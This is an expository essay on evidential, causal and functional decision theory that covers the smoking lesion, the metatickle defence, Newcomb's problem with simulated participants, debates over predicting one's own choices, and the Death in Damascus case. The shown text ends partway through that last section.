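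Since the hunter always destroys smoke-lovers, every smoke-lover that smokes gets +10. But a CDT smoke-lover doesn't know its type, and gives itself a 50% chance of surviving. It values smoking at

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that none of the other robots would ever have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover. It values smoking at about +10, and smokes.

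The +10 figure depends on what other smoke-lovers do. EDT favours smoking only if more than 90% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers, which in a half-and-half population means that smoke-lovers smoke more than nine times as often as the others. If smoke-lovers smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence of type, EDT would also value it at −40, and no smoke-lover would choose to smoke. EDT robots therefore have two stable outcomes, and they do better than CDT robots only in the one where smoke-lovers choose to smoke.

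Another commenter replied that CDT gives the right answer here too, and retold the case to show it. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, who can't tell which they are. An enchanted sword guides good people to heroic deeds and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. A good person assigns the same payoffs as a smoke-lover: +10 for taking the sword if good, −90 if evil, and 0 for leaving it. If half the people are evil and you have no idea whether you are one of them, it seems sensible to leave the sword alone.

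The commenter admits that a real person might do better. Someone who imagined wielding the sword for good and felt a warm glow could take the glow as a sign that they are good. But this uses information that the case doesn't provide. The commenter thinks the intuition for leaving the sword would be strong if nobody could introspect at all.

This is a good defence of CDT's estimate, because taking the sword is worth −40 to someone with an even chance of being evil, but it is less convincing as an objection to EDT. If good people usually take the sword and evil people never do so on purpose, then almost everyone who takes it benefits, and a good person who follows CDT misses that benefit. Whether an agent can reasonably count on this before acting is much the same question that divides EDT and CDT in Newcomb's problem.

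Demski thought the reversed case was an excellent example and wanted a rule that would get both cases right. He proposed scoring each act by its *gain*, which is how much better it does than the alternative, given the beliefs the agent would have if it learned that it had performed that act. In the original case, a smoke-lover's gain is +10 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, whatever its chance of destruction, so it smokes.

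In the reversed case, smoking again has a gain of about +10. Abstaining has a gain of −10 if the robot is a smoke-lover and +90 if it isn't, which averages more than +10 unless the robot, supposing that it abstains, is at least 80% sure that it is a smoke-lover. In a population where half are smoke-lovers, it would be at most 50% sure, so the average gain is at least +40 and the rule advises abstaining. Demski accepted this correction and agreed that the rule achieves less than he had thought.

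### A utility function the agent uses but cannot inspect

Demski admits that his robots are badly designed, and he would have preferred an example that didn't depend on a design flaw. He uses them to test an idea about why CDT might be useful. If an agent could account for every input to its decision, EDT and CDT would agree, because those inputs would screen off the act from its causes. Real agents often can't do this, so an agent using EDT mistakes some correlations for reasons to act. An agent using CDT avoids the mistake by ignoring correlations that full self-knowledge would have removed.

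The robots' epistemic module can't read their utility function. If it could, a smoke-lover would know that the hunter was going to destroy it, and EDT would value smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100. A robot of the other type would know that it was safe, and EDT would value smoking at −1 and abstaining at 0. EDT and CDT would then agree for both types. The example therefore supports CDT only for agents that we can't repair by giving them access to their own preferences. Demski acknowledges that his conclusion may depend on the details of this kind of ignorance, but suspects that other kinds are harder to avoid.

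The commenter who reversed the payoffs had a more basic complaint that the robots' calculations are inconsistent. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover, but still values the outcomes in that case using a smoke-lover's utilities. The commenter proposed that it should value each possibility using the utility function it would have if that possibility were true.

In Demski's original case, both types would then make the same calculation. Smoking gains 10 if the robot is a smoke-lover and costs 1 if it isn't, so with even odds it is worth 4.5 more than abstaining. All the robots smoke, so smoking is no evidence of their type, and EDT agrees with CDT. But half of them have paid for cigarettes they don't want. The robots all act alike, as in Sjölander's model, where agents go by the population's average utility. The lesion, or whatever makes a robot a smoke-lover,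 therefore no longer affects who smokes.

So the conflict between EDT and CDT in this case depends on a mismatch between the utilities a robot uses and the ones it believes it might have. Whether the case is a bad test depends on whether this mismatch is merely a defect. Schwarz's point that people may act on desires they are unaware of suggests that it isn't, since such people are in something like the robots' position. Demski likewise considers the robots a tolerable model of one way humans are ignorant of their own values. However, the robots get hints of their tastes only from their acts, while people usually get some from other sources too.

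One participant tried to find a conflict between CDT and EDT that did not rely on bad design. An agent can attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, with an initial 50% chance of success. It can first do a calculation, worth −10, that changes this chance to either 1% or 99%. Under CDT, doing the calculation first is worth 34.5 and attempting the mission without it is worth −450. The participant argued that an EDT agent that always did the calculation would attempt the mission only when its chance of success was 99%. The agent would therefore take the attempt itself as a sign of likely success, value an attempt without the calculation at 89, and skip the calculation.

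The reply was that EDT uses everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't yet done the calculation. Given this, attempting the mission is not evidence that it will succeed, and the agent would do badly whenever exploration led it to try. EDT therefore also recommends doing the calculation first. The participant accepted that the example had been confused, but still thought it roughly showed how badly designed an agent has to be for the two theories to recommend different actions.

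## Newcomb's problem when the agent knows how it decides

Ellery Eells considered agents who, unlike Demski's robots, know their own preferences, as well as their beliefs and how they get from these to a choice. He argued that such an agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem even if it followed EDT. In this argument, called the metatickle defence, knowledge of one's own mind has the same role as the craving in the smoking lesion, but a careful reasoner can have this knowledge even when there is no feeling to notice.

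### The metatickle defence

The argument runs as follows.

1. The predictor can forecast the choice only by detecting something that helps to cause it. That same thing therefore lies behind both the choice and the contents of the opaque box.
2. In a rational agent, this common cause affects the choice only by giving the agent certain beliefs and desires, which the agent's decision rule then turns into an act.
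3. By the time it chooses, the agent knows its beliefs, its desires and its rule, and it accepts the first two premises.
4. These known facts screen off the choice from the common cause. The agent gives the same probability to the box being full whichever act it supposes itself to perform.
5. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at any fixed probability, so EDT recommends two-boxing.

Agents that follow this advice mostly get $1,000, because a predictor that can detect the causes of their choice will usually have foreseen two-boxing.

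The screening off has to be nearly perfect. As in the smoking lesion, EDT's recommendation changes if the probabilities given the two acts differ by just over 0.1 percentage points. With a 90% predictor, the chance that the box is full is initially 80 points higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. If the agent's self-knowledge removed 99% of that difference, 0.8 points would remain, and EDT would still recommend one-boxing.

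### What the critics reject

The argument may not apply to David Lewis's partly rational agent, either because something besides its beliefs and desires influences its choice or because it can't tell exactly how strong those beliefs and desires are. Paul Horwich's agent doubts that it maximises expected utility, so it doesn't know its own decision rule.

Huttegger replies to Lewis that CDT is demanding too, because an agent has to weigh every relevant causal relationship before applying the theory. He also thinks we should compare the best version of each theory, whether or not ordinary people can follow it. That seems fair if we want to know which theory would better guide an ideal reasoner, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose now and knows that they don't fully understand their own motives.

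Brian Skyrms doubted that an EDT agent would ever acquire the knowledge that Eells assumed. In Skyrms's model of gradual deliberation, the agent can get stuck while it is still almost sure to take one box. Huttegger answers that an agent has no reason to stop examining itself just because the two acts look equally good. In his models, an agent that keeps examining itself ends up taking both boxes.

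Sobel's objection concerned cases like his popcorn problem, where neither act dominates, so it doesn't affect Newcomb's problem. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) adds that even ideal followers of EDT and CDT would hope for different things in some cases where someone else is choosing. Self-knowledge wouldn't help there. If you watch a friend play Newcomb's problem, you can't introspect on your friend's beliefs and desires, so the friend's choice is still evidence to you about what is in the box.

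Neal rejects the premise that the common cause works only through beliefs and desires. In Newcomb's problem, all the participants know the same rules and want as much money as possible. If some take one box and others take two, the difference must come from the decision rules they use, or from how well they apply them. Eells had dismissed this possibility, holding that a common cause could alter a rational person's beliefs and desires but not their decision rule, because a rational person uses the correct one. Neal objects that this requires every participant to be right about decision theory. The long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that many people stay wrong about it for decades, whichever side is correct.

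He illustrates the point with a new version of the smoking lesion. Everyone has an equally strong desire to smoke and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. The lesion causes cancer and also inclines people to use a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. The desire to smoke is no evidence of the lesion, because everyone has it. But deciding to smoke is evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend refraining.

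However, this depends on people not knowing which rule they use. Someone who knew that she followed EDT would learn nothing more about the lesion from her choice, so EDT would recommend smoking. Neal's case is therefore a good objection to the claim that knowing your beliefs and desires is enough, but not to the full defence, in which the agent also knows its rule.

Huttegger accepts that an agent may be unable to discover some influences on its choice, however much it reflects, and that the defence can then fail. If you believe that the predictor knows more about how you make decisions than you do, your choice can still be evidence about what is in the box after you have finished deliberating. In his terms, an agent acts with integrity when its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule that it considers correct. Agents who believe that they act with integrity take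 both boxes under EDT, while others may take one.

Huttegger thinks those others are in an uncomfortable position, since they expect something other than their own reasons to influence what they do. A CDT agent could be in this position too and would still take both boxes, though Huttegger thinks it might be making the right choice for the wrong reasons. He concedes quite a lot to Lewis here, since few people could honestly claim that only their reasons influence their choices.

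### What a participant may not know

Neal's condition on Newcomb's problem, that nothing a participant knows may change how reliable she takes the prediction to be, given her choice, excludes the agents that Eells described. Let C be the event that the prediction is correct, R the predictor's accuracy, and B everything the participant knows. The condition is

P(C | one box and B) = P(C | both boxes and B) = R

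Suppose an agent's self-knowledge screens off its choice, so that the box has probability q of being full whatever the agent does. If the agent takes one box, the prediction is correct when the box is full, which has probability q. If it takes both, the prediction is correct when the box is empty, which has probability 1 − q. These probabilities can't both be 90%, so by Neal's definition Eells's agent isn't facing Newcomb's problem. Neal and Eells can agree about what EDT recommends to such an agent and disagree only about whether the recommendation counts as an answer to Newcomb's problem.

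The condition also fails for his participants who set a random device to take one box with probability 0.8 or 0.2. If a participant knows that her setting is 0.8, the prediction is certain to be correct if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. If she knows that it is 0.2, the reverse is true.

The predictor is still 80% reliable for both participants. For the participant with the 0.8 setting, the chance of a correct prediction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Neal considers a weaker condition, which requires only that this overall probability equal R. His randomisers meet it, but it does not justify one-boxing under EDT, which uses the probabilities given each act.

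Knowing her setting removes the conflict between EDT and CDT over which boxes a participant should take, but the theories still disagree about which setting she should choose. Under EDT, choosing 0.8 is a sure sign that the box is full, so that setting is worth 0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,200. Choosing 0.2 is a sure sign that the box is empty, so that setting is worth 0.8 × $1,000 = $800. Under CDT, the contents of the box are the same either way, and the 0.2 setting is better by $600 because it makes her more likely to take the extra $1,000.

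### The philosophy student

Neal takes a simpler example, which needs no random device, from a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show. An oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and predicts their choices, and she has been right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only about that. When an earlier contestant takes one box, the student's classmates in the audience scoff. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

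The story is meant to make fun of two-boxers, but Neal points out that the student could have worked out that the box was empty. She knows that Cassandra predicted her choice from her profession and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. One-boxing would have got her nothing and two-boxing got her $1,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes.

Suppose instead that the student has just started her course and has never heard what philosophers think about Newcomb's problem. If she considers herself typical, her inclination is a clue to what most philosophy students do, and therefore to what Cassandra predicted, so the case may satisfy Neal's condition. But it could fail the condition again if she used to be a military intelligence officer and thinks this makes her unusual, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being good at predicting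 former intelligence officers.

### Knowing which group one belongs to

Neal also gives figures that show how much EDT's values depend on knowing what the predictor forecasts for one's own group. Suppose that there are 800 people in one group, of whom 40 take one box, and 200 in another, of whom 110 take one box. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger group. Its forecasts are correct for 77% of the people who take one box and 77% of those who take both. For a participant who knows all this, EDT gives the following values.

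| What she knows about herself | Chance the box is full if she takes one | Chance the box is full if she takes both | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not which group she is in | 77% | 23% | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| She is in the larger group | 13.9% | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| She is in the smaller group | 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

People generally know their own age and height, so a predictor that grouped them by these traits would have trouble hiding their group from them. It could use brain volume or gene variants instead.

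Knowing your group doesn't help if you don't know how the predictor treats it. Neal shows that if the groups are of equal size and you have no reason to think that they choose differently, you should still trust the prediction to degree R. An agent can therefore infer the prediction from a fact about itself only if it also knows how the predictor uses that fact.

Participants know many things about themselves that the predictor doesn't, such as whether thinking about the problem has given them a headache. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor is right 70% of the time and 20% of people share such a private characteristic. A participant who has it should put the chance of a correct prediction at about 56%, and one who lacks it at about 73%. This strictly violates the condition, but EDT still favours one-boxing for the participant who has the characteristic, with an expected payoff of $562,000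 against $439,000 for two-boxing. With the usual payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the chances of a correct prediction given each act add up to more than 1.001. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary if the aim is only to have EDT and CDT disagree.

John Pollock described a version of the problem in which the predictor bases its prediction on a gene and participants can buy a test that shows which variant they have. He thought you should obviously take both boxes after the test, whatever the result, and so should take both without it. Arif Ahmed replied that the two cases differ because your choice is evidence of what is in the opaque box only until you learn the result. In his view, you can therefore consistently take one box without the test and both boxes after it.

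Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it implies that an EDT agent would sometimes refuse even a free test for the gene. Suppose that half of all people have each variant, that the predictor is right 90% of the time, and that agreeing to the test is no evidence about your gene. If you take the test, you will take both boxes, which is worth $501,000 on average. If you don't, EDT values one-boxing at $900,000, so it tells you to refuse the test. Neal suggests that in his new lesion case EDT would have people pay for a test, but the same reasoning suggests that they would refuse that one too. Either result is odd, because the test can't change what it tests for.

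### Knowing one's policy up to random exploration

Demski developed a related argument about an EDT agent that usually does what EDT recommends but explores at random with a small probability, so that no act has probability zero. The agent knows everything about its policy except how the random choices will turn out.

Suppose an agent's policy is to take both boxes 99% of the time and one box 1% of the time, and the predictor knows the policy but can't foresee the random choice. The predictor always predicts two-boxing, so the opaque box is always empty. When the agent takes one box, it learns only that it is exploring, and the box is still empty. EDT values one-boxing at $0 and two-boxing at $1,000, so the policy is stable. If the policy were instead to take one box 99% of the time and both boxes 1% of the time, the opaque box would always be full. Two-boxing would then be worth $1,001,000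 and one-boxing $1,000,000, so EDT would recommend abandoning the policy. An EDT agent that knows its policy therefore ends up taking both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

The result reverses if the predictor can also foresee the random part. One-boxing then guarantees a full box and two-boxing an empty one, so EDT values them at $1,000,000 and $1,000. The predictor needn't be supernatural if the random part is random only to the agent. Neal's example is someone who decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. Few people know offhand whether the sum is even, but a predictor that could simulate their thoughts would find out.

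Demski thought that knowledge of its policy would make EDT agree with CDT except in extreme cases, where predictors are perfect. But they disagree even if the predictor foresees only slightly more than one exploratory act in a thousand. Suppose the predictor foresees an exploratory act with probability f and otherwise predicts whatever the policy normally does. If the agent's policy is to two-box, taking one box has a chance f of finding the million, so EDT favours it if f × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. If the policy is to one-box, EDT favours sticking to it under the same condition.

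The argument also applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An EDT agent playing against a copy of itself would normally cooperate, since its own choice is evidence of the copy's. If it knows their shared policy and the copy has different random bits, its choice is no further evidence of the copy's, and it betrays.

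### Treating the prediction as an effect

When an agent knows its own policy, EDT and CDT disagree only about things correlated with the agent's random bits. Demski proposed to remove this remaining disagreement by changing what CDT treats as an effect. Under his "Law of Logical Causality", roughly, an agent must treat an event as causally downstream of its act if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to that act.

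The rule is intended for agents whose acts are ratifiable, meaning that an act still looks best once the agent supposes that it has decided on it. Such an agent knows its decision, so it learns nothing from most events about what it will do. This is true of a lesion that works by influencing the decision, so the lesion remains a cause and the agent smokes. The agent does learn something about what it will do from the forecast of a predictor that foresees the random bits, so it must treat the forecast as an effect. CDT then counts the million as a result of taking one box and agrees with EDT.

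Demski admitted that the rule was rough and needed a formal statement. One problem arises when the lesion sometimes makes people smoke after deciding not to. Learning about the lesion then changes the probability of smoking even for somebody who knows their own decision, and Demski thought the lesion might count as an effect here. If so, a CDT agent following the rule would refrain from smoking to avoid a lesion that it already has or doesn't have, which is the kind of mistake CDT was meant to prevent.

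A commenter raised another problem, in which an agent reasons about whether a formal system of arithmetic is consistent. Learning that the system was inconsistent would change the probability of the agent's act, so by the rule the agent must believe that its act affects whether the system is consistent. Demski agreed that this seemed to lead the agent into trouble, and suspected that the case falls outside the range where his argument for the rule applies. Until someone can say where that range ends, the rule seems to describe the verdicts Demski wanted more than it explains them.

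### A participant who may be the simulation

Neal argues that with a nearly perfect predictor, the participant might not even know that she is the person choosing between real boxes. Somebody's choice could depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation, and statistics about groups of people could not capture that. He thinks the only way to reach, say, 99.99% accuracy would be to scan the participant's brain and run a detailed simulation of her deliberating in a copy of the room. The predictor would then fill the boxes according to what the simulation did.

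Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that processes information the way a conscious mind does is conscious. The simulation would then be a conscious person with the same thoughts as the participant, so someone deciding about the boxes would not know whether she was the original or the simulation. Lewis had suggested that a predictor might work by making a replica of the person, but Neal notes that neither Lewis nor several later writers considered what this would mean for the person choosing.

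Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the original to get as much money as possible in either case.

- If she is the original, taking one box costs $1,000, whatever the simulation did.
- If she is the simulation, taking one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the original's box. The original will get this whether she takes one box or two.

CDT therefore values one-boxing above two-boxing by

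0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and recommends one box. Two-boxing no longer dominates, because her act may now have a causal effect on the contents of the opaque box. EDT recommends one box too, by a margin of $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy.

CDT recommends one box as long as she thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that she is the simulation, so the probability of one half isn't essential.

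The result depends on her caring about the original even if she is the simulation. If she cared only about herself, she could ignore the possibility that she is the simulation, since nothing she did as a simulation would benefit her, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such selfishness hard to make sense of in someone who is never sure that she isn't the original. A reader who thinks that simulations can't be conscious would also reject his conclusion. On that view, the participant knows she is the original because she knows she is conscious. Neal agrees that she should then treat the prediction like one based on statistics and take both boxes.

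One could also object that this isn't Newcomb's problem, because she can't be sure that the boxes are already full or empty when she chooses. Neal accepts this as a reasonable reading, but he thinks it makes Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor impossible. He also leaves open what an artificial intelligence should do. A predictor could perfectly predict an AI on an ordinary digital computer by running an exact copy of the AI and its surroundings. But it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would contain two conscious beings or one, and he doesn't assume that the right choice is the same for an AI as for a human.

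The predictor's accuracy also depends on the participant not knowing whether she is the simulation or the original. A CDT participant who knew she was the simulation would take one box for the sake of the original, but one who knew she was the original would take both, so the prediction would be wrong.

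## Newcomb's problem when the agent is sure what it will choose

Someone who has defended two-boxing for thirty years may be certain, long before seeing the boxes, that they will take both. EDT gives that person no reason to one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that EDT recommends one-boxing unless the agent gives probability 1 to two-boxing. The exception arises because EDT's formula leaves the expected utility of an act undefined when the agent gives that act probability 0. Attempts to fill this gap lead to an older dispute about whether agents can have probabilities for their own choices while they are still deciding.

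### Dividing by zero

EDT uses the probability that the opaque box is full given that the agent takes only that box. This is the probability that both things happen, divided by the probability that the agent takes only that box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that thinks it is 50% likely to take one box gets 0.495 / 0.5, or 0.99. An agent that thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 gets 0.000099 / 0.0001, which is also 0.99. The result is the same for any probability above zero, but at zero it is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

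CDT uses the unconditional probability that the box is full, which the agent can calculate from the probability it assigns to taking one box.

| Agent's probability of taking one box | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes | CDT value of one box | CDT value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $990,000 | undefined | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 50% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
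| 0.01% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $10,098 | $11,098 |
| 0% | undefined | $11,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares leave acts with probability zero out of EDT's comparison. An agent that is sure it will take both boxes then has only that act left to consider, so EDT recommends it, and the agent's belief comes true. The same happens if the agent is sure it will take one box. Wolfgang Spohn noticed in 1977 that an EDT agent will choose any act if its beliefs about itself are extreme enough. If it were sure it would walk away without either box, EDT would recommend walking away.

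CDT and FDT don't have this problem. Under CDT, the agent's belief about what it will do changes the value of both acts, but two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more. An FDT agent asks what would follow if its decision function had a given output, which doesn't require dividing by the probability of that output. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an FDT agent that is almost certain it will take one box, and therefore 99% sure that the opaque box is full. It still leaves the $1,000 behind, because when it imagines taking both boxes, it imagines its function giving a different answer and the predictor leaving the opaque box empty. FDT does require the agent to make sense of a function giving an output that it doesn't give.

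### Three ways to give the act a value

One way to repair EDT is to stop defining conditional probabilities by division. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), the philosopher Alan Hájek prefers to treat them as *primitive*, so an agent can have one even when the division is undefined. He points out that the probability of something given itself should be 1 even if it has no probability of its own.

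If conditional probabilities are primitive, an agent that is certain it will take both boxes can still assign a probability to the box being full given that it takes one. EDT then gives a verdict, but the verdict depends on this probability, which the usual description of the case doesn't determine. The agent might go by the predictor's record and put the probability at 99%. One-boxing would be worth $990,000, so EDT would recommend it, and an agent that knew it followed EDT could not remain certain that it would take both boxes. Alternatively, the agent might reason that the predictor has surely foreseen its settled habit of two-boxing, and that taking one box would be a fluke the predictor had missed. It would then put the probability at 1%, value one-boxing at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, and take both.

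With exploration, the division always works, but the result describes what happens when the agent takes one box by accident. If the predictor can't foresee the accidents, as in Demski's argument, a habitual two-boxer who slips finds an empty box. A two-boxer who slips 1% of the time also loses $10 on average, and exploration would do more harm if some of the options were dreadful. In Hájek's example of a restaurant that offers red wine and a shot of petrol, a diner who explored would sometimes have to drink the petrol.

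The remaining repair is to forbid the agent from being certain of its choice without making its behaviour random. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study an artificial agent whose surroundings contain hidden information about it. They require the agent's model of the world to give every action a probability above zero, although its actual policy is deterministic, and they accept the resulting mismatch between model and reality. The agent never has to do anything foolish, but it can't know exactly what it will do. If it never takes one box, it also never sees results that could correct its estimate of what would happen if it did.

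### The case against predicting your own choice

If an agent that is still deciding can't have probabilities for its options, then nobody can be deliberating about Newcomb's problem while certain of the answer. The usual name for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions:

- The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent does not give any of its options a probability of zero or one. He counts Richard Jeffrey, Frederic Schick and Isaac Levi among its supporters.
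- The strong thesis is that a deliberating agent gives its options no probabilities at all. Its main defenders are Spohn and Levi.

The weak thesis is enough to keep EDT from dividing by zero, but the strong thesis removes the denominator, the act's probability, for every act.

Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent's probabilities for its own acts play no role in its choice. The agent chooses the act it likes best, however likely it thinks that act is, so an observer could never discover these probabilities from its choices.

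His other argument is about betting. Many philosophers measure an agent's *credence* in something, meaning its degree of belief, by the odds at which it would bet on it. If an agent's fair price for a bet that pays $200 if it rains is $90, its betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 45%. Now suppose a CDT agent, which thinks that taking one box costs it $1,000, is offered bets that it will take one box. It should pay $8,900 for a bet that returns $10,000 if it does, because the net gain of $1,100 more than covers the loss. But it should refuse to pay $100 for a bet that returns $1,000, because the net gain is only $900. It accepts a price of 89 cents per dollar of prize but refuses 10 cents, because its willingness to bet depends on the net gain and not on the odds. It therefore has no betting rate for one-boxing, and on this view no credence either.

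*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) starts from the act the agent prefers. Suppose someone offers the CDT agent a bet that pays $100 if it takes both boxes.

1. At a price of $99, the agent can buy the bet, take both boxes and finish a dollar ahead.
2. The same is true at any price below $100, so the fair price is $100 and the betting rate is 1.
3. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will take both boxes.
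4. It no longer regards one-boxing as possible. By the weak thesis, one-boxing is therefore no longer one of its options.

The same reasoning would remove every option that a rational agent would reject. Levi thinks a theory of choice would then be pointless, because it would have nothing left to rule out. He therefore bars these credences during deliberation. He says they would be useless if they had no connection with betting, but he doesn't say that it is incoherent to have them.

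### Replies

Rabinowicz objects to the second step. An agent with the slightest doubt that it will take both boxes should not pay $100 for the bet, since it can lose the money and can't make a profit. Being willing to buy the bet and take both boxes is different from being willing to buy the bet alone. Levi answers with a principle he shares with Schick, that an act is an option only if the agent is sure that choosing it would bring it about. So if the agent doubts that it can carry out the combination, the combination is not one of its options.

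Levi's answer works if the agent decides on the bet and the boxes in a single choice. But if the agent buys the bet now and chooses the boxes a minute later, it can be sure that it will carry out whatever it chooses and still be unsure what it will choose.

Hájek rejects the link between credences and betting rates altogether, because a bet can affect the thing being bet on. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would be much less confident, and would expect to be awake at five in the morning. Bets on one's own choices interfere with those choices in the same way. This seems to me the most damaging reply to the betting arguments, which need the link to prove anything about belief. It doesn't affect Spohn's claim that probabilities for acts play no part in choosing.

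Hájek also thinks Levi is wrong to suppose that a rational agent must be certain it will choose rationally. Even an agent with that certainty might not yet have worked out which choice is rational, and until it has, the other options remain possible as far as it knows. If a perfect reasoner would see the answer at once, it never deliberates, and the thesis doesn't apply to it. Being certain of a choice also doesn't remove the ability to choose differently, so someone who is certain they will order red wine can still order white.

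He adds several arguments in favour of such credences:

- People deciding between two jobs are uncertain which they will take, and probability is the standard way to represent uncertainty. If one employer suddenly adds $10,000 to its offer, it is natural for them to become more confident that they will accept it.
- Someone may have credences about what a certain person will choose and then discover that they are that person. It would be odd for the credences to vanish at that moment.
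- An agent usually has better evidence about its choice than onlookers do, because it can notice which way it is leaning.

Huw Price had argued that an agent has, from its own point of view, no evidence about what it will choose. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price defend a narrower version of this claim and argue that little is lost when credences lapse. When a satellite navigation system recalculates a route, it has no current answer for a few seconds, and nobody finds this paradoxical. Likewise, if Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it and is now thinking over new evidence, it would be misleading to report that she is still 75% confident. Liu and Price see deliberation as a similar process of updating.

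They trace the special feature of deliberation to what the philosopher Richard Moran calls *transparency*. If someone asks what you are going to do, you ordinarily answer by considering what you have most reason to do, not by studying yourself as an observer would. In their example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast and also whether he expects to order toast today. To the guest, the second question only repeats the first, because he learns what he will do by deciding. In a case from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists who control a volunteer's thoughts tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He predicts that he will go, but he hasn't decided to.

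Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about words. James Joyce says that deliberating agents have credences about their acts, because he treats a half-formed intention as a kind of belief about what one will do. But he also thinks it absurd to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", which is close to what Levi and Spohn wanted to rule out. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi agree on the main point. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), they allow that the ban on credences about one's own acts holds if credences are dispositions to bet, but that a trivial extension of this model makes the ban fail.

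I think they are right about Levi and Joyce but less clearly right about Hájek. He claims that credences about one's own acts are useful, for instance in theories that describe deliberation as a gradual change in those credences. Price has also suggested that a deliberating agent may have such credences, provided that they don't guide its decision. Hájek regards this as a retreat from the original thesis, because a credence that doesn't guide a decision is still a credence. He also wants a fuller account of what such credences are.

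### What each side implies for the two boxes

If the strong thesis is true, an agent has no probabilities for its own acts. Spohn thought this was a problem for EDT, since Jeffrey defined the value of an act using the probability of that act. Rabinowicz replies that the agent can still have a probability for the box being full given each act. EDT needs no other probabilities, so it still values one box at $990,000 and both boxes at $11,000.

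The metatickle defence, on the other hand, is undermined if the agent has no probabilities for its own acts. It requires an agent that knows its beliefs, desires and decision rule, and such an agent could normally work out how likely it is to take each act. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the defence as pushing the probability of one-boxing to zero, which is impossible if there is no such probability. A defender could say that the agent knows these facts but doesn't draw the conclusion from them, though that would be a strange restriction on an agent whose self-knowledge is supposed to be complete.

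Surprisingly, CDT's calculation fares worse than EDT's. Let y be the probability that the box is full and x the probability that the agent takes one box. With the 99% predictor,

y = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), so x = (y − 0.01) / 0.98

An agent that thinks the box is 50% likely to be full must also think it is 50% likely to take one box. So if it may not assign probabilities to its own choices, it may not assign one to the box being full either. Hájek makes this point about CDT in general: when acts are correlated with the states that CDT weighs, an agent without credences about its acts can't calculate the values CDT gives them. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can choose by dominance instead.

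Price's view, also discussed with the smoking lesion, bars an agent from assigning probabilities to its own acts and from treating its own choice as evidence about the past. Price takes the second idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If it is right, the box is equally likely to be full given either act, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

If Joyce and Hájek are right that deliberating agents can have credences about their own choices, the metatickle defence can get started, but it fails if the agent knows too much about itself. If the agent's known beliefs, desires and rule make two-boxing certain, the probability of a full box given one-boxing is again 0 / 0, which is undefined, so the agent can't compare it with the probability given two-boxing. The defence therefore needs either an agent that knows itself almost completely, but not quite, or primitive conditional probabilities, which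 Hájek favours.

For CDT, an agent's opinion about its own choice rarely matters. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, says that the agent should consider what it is likely to do only when this bears on what its acts would cause. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's opinion makes no difference to the choice, because two-boxing dominates. It matters when neither act dominates and choosing an act is evidence that the act will turn out badly.

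## Death in Damascus and Murder Lesion when the agent keeps predicting itself

In Death in Damascus and Murder Lesion, neither act dominates, so CDT's advice depends on what the agent predicts it will do. The more confident the agent becomes that it will do what CDT currently recommends, the worse that act looks, until CDT recommends the other one.

### Two unstable cases

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced Death in Damascus in 1978. Soares and Levinstein (2017) added dollar values in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In their version, you are in Damascus when Death knocks on your door and tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or you can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday Death predicted which city you would choose, and he must go there whatever you do. His predictions are perfect. You die if you and Death are in the same city, and you value your life at $1,000.

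| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

EDT recommends staying, because an agent that stays will find Death in Damascus and get $0, while one that flees will find him in Aleppo and lose a dollar as well. FDT also recommends staying, because Death has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, so his prediction would change if the function's output did.

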